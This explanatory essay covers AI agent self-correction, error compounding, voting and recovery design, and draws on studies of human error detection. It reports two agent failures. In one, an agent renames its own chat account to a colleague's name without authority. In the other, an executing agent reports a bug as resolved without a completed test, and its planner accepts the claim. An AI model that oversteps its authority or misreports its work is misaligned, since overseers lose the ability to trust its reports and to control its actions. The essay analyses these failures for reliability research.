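# Self-correction by AI agents and designing for recovery when they fail

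## What counts as detecting, repairing and recovering from an error

In research on artificial intelligence, self-correction means a language model repairing its own errors. This has become a practical concern because companies now let models send messages, edit files and make payments, which can do damage before anyone looks. A model that only answers questions can be wrong without doing much harm, since a person reads the answer before anything happens. People doing the same work as these models catch many of their own slips within seconds, and well-designed tools let them reverse many of the rest, for example with an undo key or a bin that keeps deleted files for a month. For software that acts on its own, the main questions are whether it can catch its errors and what engineers should build around it for the times when it cannot. Researchers use "error", "recovery" and "self-correction"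 to mean several different things, so the terms need to be defined first.

### The agent loop

An agent is a language model run in a loop. A person gives it an instruction. The model writes its reasoning and chooses an action, usually a tool call, which is a request to run a command, click a button or query a service. Ordinary software carries out the call and adds the result, called an observation, to the model's input. Then the model chooses again. The trace is the recorded sequence of reasoning, actions and observations in one run.

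Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, put the loop in one line. If $g$ is the goal and $\tau_{\le t}$ the trace up to step $t$, the agent draws its next action from a policy $\pi$:

$$a_{t+1} \sim \pi(\cdot \mid g, \tau_{\le t})$$

The agent's next action depends on its goal and the trace, and the world affects that action only through the observations in the trace. If the trace contains a false statement about the world, the agent may base its next action on it.

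The harness is the software around the model. It builds the model's input, runs the tool calls, stores the state of the run and determines when the run ends. Two agents with the same model and different harnesses can behave quite differently, because a harness may retry a failed call, cut off a loop or request a person's approval without the model's involvement.

### A run that went wrong

*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on office work in an imaginary software firm. The firm has a code host, a file store, a project tracker and a chat service, and a language model plays the agent's colleagues. The agent can use a command line, run Python code and browse the web.

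*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs one of the released runs from its log. The agent used Amazon's Nova Pro model. It had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, over the company chat for the location of a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server.

The agent was logged in to the chat service as an administrator. It opened the user administration page with its second browser action, and seven actions later it had changed the name and username of its own account to "Alex Turner". The staff directory now listed two people with that name. The agent guessed one web address for the repository and one for the company wiki, and ran two web searches, but none of these worked. It then opened a private conversation with a different colleague, Mike Chen, and wrote a message that began "Hi Alex". After that, it answered all 81 prompts to continue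 by saying it was waiting for Alex Turner. The run ended after 22 minutes with nothing copied, no server running and the account still under the false name.

Xu and colleagues mention the same pattern among their common failures, though they describe the agent as renaming another user; Wang and colleagues found in the log that the account was the agent's own. The model is old, and one can't tell from a single run how often agents behave like this. The run is still useful because the agent changed the outside world only twice in 98 turns, once by renaming an account and once by writing to the wrong person, so a reader can follow each change to its end.

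### Slips and mistakes, faults and failures

Psychologists who study human error sort errors by where things went wrong. In a slip, a person intends the right action but carries it out wrongly, such as by reaching for the salt and picking up the sugar. In a lapse, they forget a step. In a mistake, they do what they planned, but the plan was wrong.

Renaming the account was a mistake, because the agent set out to do it and did it. Writing "Hi Alex" to Mike Chen looks like a slip, since the greeting fits the task but the recipient does not. Leaving the account renamed would be a lapse only if the agent had meant to change it back, and Wang and colleagues report no such plan. These categories fit agents loosely. People can say what they intended, but the nearest equivalent in an agent is the reasoning it wrote before acting, which may not be what produced the action. The distinction is still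 useful because comparing an action with the agent's plan can expose a slip, which conflicts with the plan, but not a mistake like the renaming, which follows it.

Engineers who build dependable computers use a different set of terms, which describe the system rather than anyone's intentions. A fault is the cause of an error, an error is a wrong state of the system, and a failure occurs when the service departs from its specification. A fault may lie dormant without producing an error, and an error may disappear before it causes a failure.

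Whether something is a failure therefore depends on the specification. Wang and colleagues define a task by an outcome the agent must reach, conditions that must stay true throughout, a set of actions the agent has authority to take, and a budget. In the example, the outcome was a copied repository and a running server, and the authorised actions did not include writing to the user directory. By this definition, the run failed within its first dozen or so actions, when the agent changed a directory without authority, and again at the end, when there was no server. No later success could have cancelled the first failure. A malformed tool call that the agent fixes on its next turn is an error that never became a failure.

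The run had two sorts of wrong state. An account in the chat service had a false name, and the trace in the agent's own input recorded that Alex Turner had received a question. Both were latent errors, meaning their effects persisted unseen for some steps. Papers on language models often use "error" for the wrong act as well as the wrong state. Duan and colleagues, for example, adopt the engineers' definition but also count incorrect tool calls as errors. This looser usage does little harm as long as it is clear whether someone claims to have repaired the act or the state.

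### Four abilities

"The agent recovered from its error" can mean at least four things.

- **Noticing** that something is wrong.
- **Locating** the step or the belief that is at fault.
- **Correcting** it, so that the work from then on is right.
- **Undoing** the effects it has already had.

A small success in one web run that Duan and colleagues annotated shows how detection, repair and recovery fit together. The agent had to fill in a departure field on the airline Delta's website. At step 3 it selected the browser's address bar instead, and at step 4 it typed "SEA" there. It recognised the problem at step 5, then reopened Delta and resumed the query at step 8. Because it noticed the error two steps after the first wrong action, it had little to search through to locate the mistake, and it only had to reopen the page to undo it. Repair took three more steps. A measure that recorded only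 whether the agent recovered would not show how the delay was split between noticing and repair.

Noticing is the hardest of the four to observe, since researchers see only what the agent writes and does. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025), a test of how agents go wrong when their surroundings do something unexpected, scores agents on three levels when an action has had no effect. An agent gets two points if it acknowledges that the action did nothing and adapts, one point if it behaves suitably without any stated reasoning about the failure, and none if it carries on as though the action had worked. The middle level is there because an agent can behave correctly without having identified the problem. Duan and colleagues also allow for this. They describe an agent that keeps switching between two product pages although it already knows that one product is over budget and the other meets every requirement.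 It eventually picks the right product, which ends the loop, but the trace need not contain any sign that the agent recognised it was in one.

In the renamed-account run, the agent didn't notice its error, even though the directory on the screen listed two Alex Turners and the conversation header showed Mike Chen's name. It did change course when its guessed addresses and searches failed, but those failures were obvious. A message to the wrong person is delivered without an error message, and the only later symptom is silence, which could also mean that a colleague is busy.

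The agent never used the other three abilities, so we cannot tell from this run whether it had them. To locate the error, it would have had to trace the lack of a reply back to the conversation header. People could still disagree about the root-cause step, the earliest action that put a run on the wrong course and was never reversed. Wang and colleagues place it at the decision to alter the directory instead of searching it. One could instead place it at the misdirected message, because the wait follows directly from that message, and a message to Mike Chen from an account with its proper name would have led to the same wait. Since two readers can disagree about where even a short run went wrong, any statistic that depends on such judgements should be treated with caution.

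The agent could easily have corrected its error by sending the same question to the real Alex Turner. If he had answered, the agent might then have copied the repository and started the server, and a scoring program that checked only for those two things would have passed the run even though the account still had the wrong name. Undoing needs its own place on the list because an agent can finish a task and leave damage behind. Duan and colleagues also separate local recovery, the removal of one error within a run, from task completion, since an agent can repair every error it makes and still run out of time.

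### Where the correction comes from

Intrinsic self-correction is when a model revises its answer with no information beyond what it had when it first answered. Experimenters usually test it by asking a model a question, asking it to review its answer, and comparing the two answers. External feedback is information about the work from outside the model, such as a test result, a tool's output or a reviewer's comment. A verifier is any program, model or person that judges whether a piece of work is correct. Experimenters sometimes use an oracle label, the known right answer, to tell the model when it was wrong. The model then doesn't have to detect the error itself, so the result does not carry over to settings where nobody has the answer.

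This distinction is less clear for agents, because every observation comes from outside. The header with Mike Chen's name in it was external information that the harness had put into the model's input, so the agent had feedback but failed to use it. A check that compared the intended recipient with the actual one would have added no new fact, but it would have forced a comparison that the agent did not make. Wang and colleagues list such a check among the controls needed in this case, along with a rule against directory changes and a rule that hands a stalled run to someone else after a fixed number of identical turns.

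Conversely, a message from another agent can look like feedback but carry no evidence. Wang and colleagues describe a run of HyperAgent, a system in which one agent plans and others execute, on a bug in the plotting library Matplotlib. The executing agent ran a test script that opened an interactive window, so the only text it got back was a notice about fonts. It noted that someone would have to operate the plot by hand, but still reported to the planner that the issue "has been resolved", ending with the remark that "the above output is just an example". The planner thanked it for running the test, declared the solution tested and ended the task, although the report was not based on a completed test.

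### What the agent remembers and what it has changed

The last distinction is between the agent's own state and the state of the world. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) calls the first epistemic state, which consists of the agent's context, beliefs and accumulated information. Because epistemic state is data, a program can always return it to an earlier point by deleting whatever was added after that point. World state is whatever the agent's actions have changed outside it. It can be restored only in part, depending on whether each action has an exact inverse, an acceptable substitute for one, or neither.

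Suppose an operator had saved the agent's context just before the agent opened the administration page. A saved state like this is a checkpoint, and returning to it is a rollback. After the rollback, the model's input would no longer include the renaming, the message to Mike Chen or any indication that Alex Turner had been asked. But the rollback would not change the chat service's separate database, so the directory would still list two Alex Turners.

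The agent might even be worse off than before. Its context would no longer contain any record of the change, and a search for Alex Turner would return the agent's own account as well as the real one. The rollback also would not remove the reason for the original decision. The agent would be back at the same point with the same instruction and administrator's rights, and it could well choose the same shortcut again.

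To restore the account, someone who has the right permissions and knows the old name has to change it back in the chat service. The message to Mike Chen is harder to repair, because he may already have read it. The best available remedy is a compensating action, which offsets an earlier action that nobody can erase, as a refund does for a payment. Here a short apology would do. Xu and colleagues could avoid this problem by resetting their imaginary company to its starting data, but a real firm that restored its chat server to the previous morning would also delete everything its staff had written since.

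Evidence on these abilities comes from studies of people, controlled experiments and benchmarks on models, recorded runs, incident reports, and engineers' tests and working habits. Experiments can isolate noticing and correcting errors, but usually on tasks where the model can't damage anything outside itself. Incident reports show real damage but seldom reveal how often the same agent caught its errors in time. Because these kinds of evidence have different strengths, a claim that agents can or cannot recover from their errors needs support from more than one.

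## How error rates, detection and delay combine

An agent that takes a hundred steps has a hundred chances to go wrong, so an error rate that hardly matters in a single answer can ruin a long task. Simple arithmetic can be used to estimate roughly how many errors an agent must catch, and how soon, for correction to make a difference. These estimates usually assume that errors are independent, and researchers have tested that assumption in several ways.

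### Small error rates over many steps

Suppose an agent gets each step wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, the errors are independent, and one uncorrected error ruins the task. Its chance of completing $n$ steps is

$$P(\text{success}) = (1-\varepsilon)^n$$

With an error rate of 1% per step, the agent completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time. If the agent or its harness catches and repairs a share $c$ of the errors before any later step depends on them, the effective error rate falls from $\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon(1-c)$. Repairing 80% of errors this way lowers the rate to 0.2% per step and raises the success rate to about 82%.

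Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to find the number of steps at which the success rate has fallen to some level $s$:

$$H_s \approx \frac{\ln s}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)}$$

For $s = 0.5$, this gives 69 steps at a 1% error rate and 346 at 0.2%, so an agent that cuts its error rate from 1% to 0.2% by catching four errors in five can do tasks about five times as long. Halving the error rate from 1% to 0.5% doubles the length, although accuracy on single steps improves by only half a percentage point.

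But catching a fixed share of errors only postpones the decline. Over 1,000 steps, the agent that catches 80% of its errors succeeds about 14% of the time. To get back to 82%, it would have to catch 98% of them.

### Does the chance of failure stay constant?

If errors are independent, an agent has a half-life, like a radioactive atom. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, looked for this pattern in data from METR, a research organisation that tests agents on software, cybersecurity and reasoning tasks. METR records how long people take over each task and describes an agent by its 50% horizon, the task length in human working time at which it succeeds half the time. Ord found that a constant chance of failure per human-minute fitted the data about as well as METR's own curve, which has one more adjustable parameter. If $T_{50}$ is the 50% horizon, the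 success rate on a task of length $t$ is

$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}$$

Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent can be highly reliable only on short tasks. An agent with a half-life of one hour would succeed on 80% of tasks that take about 19 minutes and 99% of tasks that take about 52 seconds.

Real agents do somewhat worse on short tasks than a constant failure rate would imply. A constant rate would make the 80% horizon about three times shorter than the 50% horizon, but in METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), it was four to six times shorter. The best model in the data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes.

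Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes, but the shape of the curve can't show how much they repair. An agent that repairs a constant 80% of its errors also has a constant failure rate, only a lower one. The comparison with people is more suggestive. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half and more than 20% of the time on twelve-hour tasks, where a constant failure rate would predict about 6%. This may be because people are better at fixing parts of a job that went wrong. But the curve also pools people of different ability, and Ord points out that pooling alone could flatten it.

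In February 2026, Ord withdrew the constant-rate hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new analysis had fitted a Weibull curve to the data. The curve's shape parameter equals 1 when the failure rate is constant and is below 1 when the rate declines during a task. The estimated shape was about 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for people. The change matters most at high reliability. With a shape of 0.6, an agent with a one-hour 50% horizon would reach 99% success only on tasks of about three seconds. METR's curve fits slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon twenty times longer, so Ord calls such horizons "deeply uncertain".

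*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the curve compares different tasks, so it cannot establish that an agent which survives the early steps has understood the task and become less likely to fail. For example, an agent might have a failure rate that is constant within each task, with a half-life of 15 minutes on half of the tasks and four hours on the other half. Its average success rate would be about 73% on 15-minute tasks, 45% on one-hour tasks and 25% on four-hour tasks. Extrapolating from the first figure at a constant rate would give 28% on one-hour tasks and less than 1% on four-hour tasks. The failure rate appears to fall with length only because the hard tasks drop out of the successes early.

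Zhao therefore used repeated runs of the same task. If the failure rate is constant within a task, two runs both succeed about as often as one run succeeds on tasks twice as long. If they both succeed more often than that, the rate rises as the task goes on. For all five of the strongest models in METR's older data release, the estimates suggested a rising rate. They depend on assumptions that can't be tested with the data, for example that long tasks are no harder per minute than short ones. In the newer release, the result no longer held for any of the ten strongest models when Zhao kept only tasks with human times measured directly. Difficulty for an agent might also grow faster than the time a person needs. Determining whether the failure rate rises within a task would take runs of the same task at several lengths.

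*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) comes closer to that by generating tasks with different numbers of steps. Across 10,664 runs of nine models, a geometric decline in success fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. A constant error rate per step produces this kind of decline. In the other eight, success followed a threshold or cliff, with strong models staying nearly perfect up to some length and then failing. The formula is a fair first approximation, but a team that tests an agent only on short tasks could miss a cliff.

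### Errors that lead to more errors

Independence also fails if one error makes the next more likely. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a simple task that required no planning or outside knowledge. They gave the model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

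Nearly all the models got the first turn right. But even Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. That corresponds to an average accuracy of no more than about 95.5% per turn, well below its score on the first. Accuracy fell as the turns went on, even though a turn counted as correct if the model added correctly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong.

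The decline could have come from the growing length of the input or from the errors in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, models of more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect, so length alone had little effect on their accuracy. As the share of errors in the history rose, accuracy fell, even in these large models. The researchers call this self-conditioning. They suggest it happens because language models learn largely by predicting what comes next in a text, and after a run of wrong totals another wrong total is a likely continuation.

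Qwen3 models that write out their reasoning before answering were the exception. They kept the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because reinforcement learning trained them to get the answer right instead of continuing the text. The experiment also removed their reasoning from earlier turns, and their new reasoning did not refer back to past answers, so the result may not extend to an agent that has to rely on its own earlier conclusions.

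Deleting all but the most recent turns helped models without reasoning. This works for a running total because the model needs only the last value. But an agent that has acted on the outside world would lose its record of those actions, as it would in a rollback.

Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that self-conditioning might explain about 20% of them on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, 33% on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 48% on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text. These figures are weaker evidence than the experiments that injected errors, because an agent may also repeat a mistake when its original cause is still there. Where self-conditioning does occur, repairing an error early helps more than the compounding formula implies, because it also makes errors in later steps less likely.

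### When a review lowers accuracy

The formula above also assumed that correction never damages anything. A reviewer who doesn't know the right answer will sometimes change a correct one. Let $a$ be the share of answers that are right before a review, $h$ the share of wrong answers that the review repairs, and $f$ the share of right answers that it spoils. Accuracy afterwards is

$$a' = a(1-f) + (1-a)h$$

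The review helps only if it repairs more answers than it spoils:

$$(1-a)h > af$$

Suppose 80% of answers are right, and the review repairs 30% of the wrong ones and spoils 10% of the right ones. Out of 100 answers, it repairs 6 and spoils 8, so accuracy drops to 78%. This happens even though the repair rate is three times the spoiling rate, because there are four times as many right answers as wrong ones.

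As the original answers get better, the review has to become more careful. With the repair rate held at 30%, these are the highest spoiling rates at which a review still breaks even:

| Answers right before review | Highest tolerable spoiling rate |
|---|---|
| 50% | 30% |
| 80% | 7.5% |
| 90% | 3.3% |
| 99% | 0.3% |

A review that improves a weak model can therefore harm a strong one, and repeating the review does not help the strong model either. If both rates stay the same from round to round, accuracy moves towards $h/(h+f)$, which is 75% in the example, regardless of the starting accuracy.

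With an oracle label, the spoiling rate is zero, so any repair is a gain. Without one, experimenters have to measure both the repair rate and the spoiling rate, because counting only repaired answers can make a harmful review look useful.

Models can also make mistakes when they check their work. Sinha and colleagues asked models to verify their previous total, and recalculate it if necessary, before adding the next number. The Gemma3 models improved at first, but the extra text filled their context windows, which limit how much input they can take, and their accuracy then collapsed sooner than without the checks. The Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved, and some made arithmetic errors while checking.

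### Voting

Instead of asking a model whether its answer is right, one can ask the original question several times and compare the answers. Under one such rule, sampling continues until one answer leads every other by $k$ votes. Suppose only two answers are possible and each sample is right with probability $p$. If the right answer wins after $w$ wrong votes, it has $w+k$ votes, and that sequence of votes has probability $p^{w+k}(1-p)^w$. Turning every vote into its opposite gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with probability $p^w(1-p)^{w+k}$. The first is $(p/(1-p))^k$ times as likely as the second. Since every winning sequence has such a mirror image, the same ratio holds for the totals, and the right answer wins with probability

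$$\frac{p^k}{p^k+(1-p)^k}$$

At $p = 0.9$, requiring a three-vote lead cuts the error rate from 10% to about 0.14%. At $p = 0.4$, the same rule lowers the chance of a right answer from 40% to 23%, because voting favors whichever answer is more common.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied this rule to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, models working alone usually failed beyond five or six disks.

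The researchers gave each move to a separate call of a small model, GPT-4.1 mini. Each call received the rules, a strategy for choosing the next move, the previous move and the current position, and had to return one move and the resulting position. The input left out the rest of the history, so past errors could not build up in it. The system discarded responses that were too long or badly formatted, because they were wrong more often, and accepted an answer once that answer led by three votes. The system completed the whole puzzle without an error.

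If each sample has an error rate of one in a thousand, the chance of a perfect million-move run is practically zero without voting, about 35% with a lead of two votes, and about 99.9% with a lead of three, which is why a lead of three was enough. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

The calculation fails when samples share an error. At move 10,241 the system needed 18 votes. In the wrong samples that Meyerson and colleagues print, the model mistook the bottom disk on one peg for the top one and chose the same illegal move. The samples gave different resulting positions, so they counted as separate answers and split the vote for the wrong move. If most samples had agreed on one wrong answer, extra votes would have made that answer more likely to win. Even if one move in a million were like that, a run of this length would have about a 65% chance of including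 at least one. Separate reviewers have the same weakness if they tend to miss the same errors.

The puzzle also suits voting unusually well because it has a known strategy and divides into tiny steps, each with exactly one right move. The run shows that a system can carry out a given plan reliably for a very long time, but it doesn't test whether the plan is good. Voting can remove errors that vary from sample to sample, but it offers little protection against a mistake the model tends to repeat, as it might with the renamed account.

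### The recovery window

Voting takes place before an action. Once an agent has acted, the time it takes to respond matters as well. Someone or something has to detect the error, decide what to do, stop the agent and reverse the effect, all before the recovery window $W$ closes:

$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{stop}} + t_{\text{reverse}} \le W$$

A bin that keeps deleted files for 30 days leaves time for a person to check it weekly. An email service that holds each message for ten seconds doesn't give a person time to read it, so the check has to be automatic or happen before the agent sends anything. Better detection can't make up for a slow decision. If an alarm sounds within a second but the only person allowed to stop the agent answers after an hour, a 30-minute window for undoing the action has already closed.

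In the compounding formula, $c$ should include only errors caught in time to repair the damage. For the agent with a 1% error rate whose checks find 80% of its errors, the success rate over 100 steps is about 82% if all of those finds come in time. If only half do, $c$ is 0.4 and the success rate is about 55%.

An agent that keeps acting while nobody has noticed makes the repair longer too. Suppose it enters wrong payments at a rate of $r$ a minute, cancelling each one takes $u$ minutes, and the bank will send the whole batch $W$ minutes after the first wrong entry. If detecting the problem, deciding and stopping the agent take $D$ minutes together, there are $rD$ payments to cancel, and the condition becomes

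$$D(1+ru) \le W$$

If the payment agent enters six payments a minute, each takes half a minute to cancel, and the bank sends them all in an hour, staff have 15 minutes to stop the agent. By then it has entered 90 payments, and cancelling them takes the remaining 45 minutes. If the agent could enter only one payment a minute, staff would have 40 minutes to stop it, even with no improvement in detection. The trading firm Knight Capital faced a much faster version of this problem in 2012, when faulty software flooded the stock market with orders.

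## How people catch their own errors

Researchers have reported that people catch between 0% and about 86% of their own errors, depending on the task and the counting method. People are usually better at catching slips than mistakes, because a slip conflicts with what they meant to do. Every method of study misses some errors, so a detection rate means little unless the reader knows how researchers measured it.

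### Diaries

*Detection of Everyday Errors* (Sellen, 1994) analysed nearly 600 slips and mistakes from a diary study and sorted them by how people noticed them. It described three modes of detection, which *Prospective issues for error detection* (Blavier, Rouy and colleagues, 2005) illustrates with everyday cases. In action-based detection, people notice the error from the action itself, as when a typist knows without looking at the screen that a finger has hit the wrong key. In outcome-based detection, they notice it from the result, as when someone who tends to write the old year in January looks back at the date and finds the error. In detection through a limiting function, they notice it because a constraint blocks the next step, such as a door that won't open with the wrong key.

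*Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain* (Alexander, 1998) gives figures from Sellen's 1990 diary study of 75 people. They noticed about 40% of the errors from the outcome, 11% from the action itself, and 8% because something stopped them from continuing, which Sellen called a limiting function. Another person caught 16%. The remaining 26% were lapses, which Sellen set aside because people noticed them differently, for example when something reminded them of the forgotten step.

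People can detect an error from its outcome only if they expect a particular result, can perceive the actual one, are looking at it, and connect the surprise with their own action. The agent that wrote to Mike Chen instead of Alex Turner, for example, received no reply to alert it to the mistake.

A diary can show how people notice errors but not what share they notice, because people can't record errors they missed. It also misses corrections that happen too fast to remember. In reaction-time experiments that Blavier and colleagues describe, participants sometimes began to contract the muscle for the wrong response, too weakly to produce it, before giving the right one. They made ten times as many of these incipient errors as real ones, and corrected all of them in time.

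### Thinking aloud

A researcher has to follow the whole task to count the errors that people miss. Allwood and Montgomery (1982), in *Detection of errors in statistical problem solving*, asked ten people to think aloud while solving two statistics problems, and instructed ten to check the previous step after each new one. The participants made 56 errors and caught 25. Their most common clue was an extreme value in a calculation. The instructed checks removed nine errors, but people tended to do them without much thought.

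In 1984, Allwood published a similar study of 16 people. By Alexander's account, they caught 69% of their errors, including 87% of execution errors, which resemble slips, but only 52% of errors in the choice of method. These two kinds made up 83% of all errors, which implies that people caught only about a quarter of the rest. More than half of those remaining errors were skipped steps, which are hard to notice because they leave no odd result to look at.

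People usually caught execution errors by suddenly recognising them. With errors of method, they were about as likely to start from a vague suspicion that something was off as from sudden recognition. Checks made without any suspicion exposed only 2% of execution errors and 5% of method errors, which could mean that the checks worked badly or that people seldom checked.

The highest detection rate comes from a 1987 experiment by Rizzo and colleagues, in which 16 people solved problems with a computer database and caught 1,097 of their 1,277 errors. In one version of the task, participants missed 32% of the mistakes they made while planning how to solve an unfamiliar problem, but only 5% of slips and lapses. In the other version, which used the same kind of software, the gap nearly disappeared, and participants missed 18% of these mistakes and 16% of slips and lapses.

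These were small studies of people who worked alone, mostly at their own pace and without distractions. Talking through the work may also have made them pay closer attention to it than usual.

### Observers and incident reports

People at work can catch far fewer of their own errors. In a 1962 hospital study by Barker, which Alexander also describes, an observer recorded 93 medication errors by nine nurses, and the nurses noticed none of them. More than a third were missed doses. The investigators estimated that about 51,000 such errors happened in a year, compared with 36 reports on file.

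The nurses worked from medication cards, and nobody rechecked the cards against the doctor's original orders. When a patient did badly on the wrong medication, staff noticed but blamed the illness or a reaction to the drug, both of which were plausible explanations.

For her own study, Alexander analysed 245 reports from airline crews to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a confidential American scheme through which pilots and others report incidents. She could tell who had caught the error in 224 of them. An air traffic controller caught it in 53% of these, the person who had made it in 24%, the other crew member in 19%, and other ground staff in the rest.

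Pilots probably catch more of their own errors than the quarter found in these reports. The scheme waives penalties for many unintentional violations, so pilots have the most reason to report an error that a controller has already seen, and little reason to report one they fixed within a second. Slips made up only 20% of Alexander's cases, whereas execution errors made up 62% of Allwood's. This fits the idea that pilots correct most slips before there is anything to report, although flying and statistics are very different tasks. The pilot responsible had caught only 14% of the reported slips, a rate that did not differ statistically significantly from the rates for lapses and mistakes.

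The reports are more useful for finding out how crews catch errors. Alexander could identify the clue in 120 incidents where a crew member had noticed the problem. Routine checks were the most common clue, at 31%, compared with 13% for alarms and 4% for limiting functions. For lapses, the share for routine checks rose to 47%. Routine checks may work better in a cockpit than in a statistics problem because a pilot compares the aircraft's settings and performance with the flight plan, while someone who rechecks a calculation may just repeat the same working.

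Air traffic controllers are even better placed to catch a pilot's error, because they know which altitude they assigned and can see the aircraft's actual altitude. A pilot who misheard the instruction can't find the error by comparing what they did with what they meant to do, because the two match.

*On error management*, an article on lessons from aviation, points out that incident reports can't show how common errors are because they are voluntary. Airlines also use line operations safety audits, in which trained observers ride in the cockpit and record errors on ordinary flights. The audits count deliberate violations as errors, for example when a crew performs a checklist from memory. A detection rate from an audit should exclude these cases, since the crew already know what they are doing. Observers can see a wrong altitude setting but not a misunderstanding that hasn't yet affected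 anyone's actions, and crews may take more care when someone is watching.

### Holding on to a wrong diagnosis

Simulators let researchers put several crews through the same emergency, knowing its cause in advance. Work on control rooms by David Woods in 1984, cited by Blavier and colleagues, found that operators easily caught their own execution errors but needed an outsider to correct a wrong diagnosis. *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) describes a later review of simulated and real nuclear emergencies, which found that corrections came mainly from other crew members with a fresh point of view, so the outsider could be a colleague. Neither account gives counts, so they support the general pattern but not the claim that crews never correct their own diagnoses.

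Woods and colleagues call the problem fixation. The first diagnosis usually fits the evidence available then, but people keep to it as contrary evidence arrives. Some jump from one explanation to another without considering the right one. Others repeat the same action or recheck the same readings although nothing changes. Still others explain away every warning and carry on as if nothing were wrong. The agent that kept waiting for Alex Turner looks like a case of repetition, but the cause may not be the same as in people.

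One case shows how equipment can support a wrong belief. During heart surgery, a device was meant to control the flow of a drug that lowers blood pressure. A closed valve blocked the line, and the device sounded an alarm because no drug was flowing. When someone opened the valve, the drug ran freely into the patient. The device measured flow by detecting separate drops, so it could not detect a continuous stream and gave the same alarm as before. As the patient's blood pressure fell, a physician pressed the "off" button, which cut the device's power but did not stop the drug.

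The team believed the device was off, so they looked elsewhere for the cause of the low blood pressure. They still gave the right drugs to raise it and put the patient on a heart bypass machine, and the patient suffered no lasting harm. They found the empty drug bag only later. They could treat the effect without finding the error because they could see the patient's blood pressure on a display.

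Crews can also do much better than the research on fixation might suggest. In *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies*, Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994) examined 38 cases in which crews from two nuclear plants handled difficult emergencies. In one scenario, a valve was leaking while the crew were also cooling the plant, and the written procedures gave no guidance on the leak. Operators had to realise that the cooling explained only part of what they saw, and most crews did. Some crews also noticed that a procedure had led them into an unproductive loop and found a way out.

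Roth and colleagues show that most crews reached the right diagnosis, but in each scenario at least one crew, or roughly 10%, had trouble finding the source of the problem and responding to it. These results are compatible with those of Woods, because the work on fixation describes what tends to happen after a crew has settled on a wrong diagnosis.

Simulators may make crews look better than they are, since people in a training exercise expect something to go wrong. But investigators of real accidents know the outcome, so they may think a warning was clearer than it seemed at the time. Woods and Cook's *Perspectives on Human Error* describes a study in which anaesthetists judged identical care more harshly when they learned that the patient had done badly. Counts of "missed" warnings in accident reports may therefore exaggerate how obvious the error was.

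Outside observers can miss errors too. Doireau and colleagues, cited by Blavier and colleagues, found that outsiders caught errors more easily if they knew the field and were watching at the time. Outsiders were also better at catching mistakes than slips, whereas people checking their own work are usually better at catching slips. This difference is a good reason to combine self-checks with outside review.

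### Designing for recovery

In 1947, two psychologists studied military pilots whom investigators had blamed for crashes. According to Woods and Cook, the psychologists, Fitts and Jones, found that the design of cockpit displays and controls led pilots to misread instruments and operate the wrong controls. Pilots often caught these errors in time to prevent harm, and the remedy was to change the cockpit design.

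In *Understanding adverse events*, Reason (1995) argues that organisations can reduce human fallibility but never eliminate it, and that different kinds of error need different remedies. Woods and colleagues draw on Reason and on the designers Donald Norman and Clayton Lewis to argue that reliable systems must help people recover from errors before they do damage.

Making outcomes visible can help people catch their own errors. In the operating theatre, a sensor hid the chamber where drops should have been falling, and an aluminium shield hid the falling level in the drug bag. A direct view of either might have led the team to the device much sooner.

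Designers can also block wrong actions. In one of Alexander's examples, a first officer tried to enter a restriction into the flight computer, which rejected it. He tried again before discovering that he was using the wrong mode. A clear reason for the rejection might have spared him the second attempt. Few of the detected errors recorded in diaries and incident reports were caught by such blocks, but this may understate their value, since a block that works well leaves nothing to report. Their main weakness is that designers can block only the errors they foresee.

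Undo gives people more time to correct an error. For instance, a word processor that keeps a temporary copy of a file lets its user recover from an accidental deletion. But as Alexander points out, someone first has to notice the error. Even if a dose of medicine could be taken back, an undo button would not have helped Barker's nurses, because they didn't know anything was wrong.

The most promising way to catch a wrong diagnosis is to have someone else check it. Pilots read instructions back to controllers, who can then correct a misunderstanding. Woods and colleagues also suggest having some members of a team assess an emergency separately, or assigning someone to criticise the team's assessment. Both are meant to keep the reviewer from adopting the first diagnosis along with everyone else.

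### Possible counterparts in agents

Each of these ways of catching errors has a plausible counterpart in an agent, but studies of people can't show whether the counterparts work. The comparison is weakest for review by a second person. A reviewing model often reads the same trace as the agent, including any false statements in it, and may have been trained on much the same data. Giving the reviewer a fresh context solves only the first problem. Two human operators may share their training too, but they usually differ more in experience than two copies of one model.

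Air traffic control suggests giving the reviewer the original instruction and direct access to the system the agent is changing, so that the reviewer doesn't have to rely on the agent's account. In the HyperAgent run, the planner would have been more likely to notice that the test was incomplete if it had inspected the test output itself.

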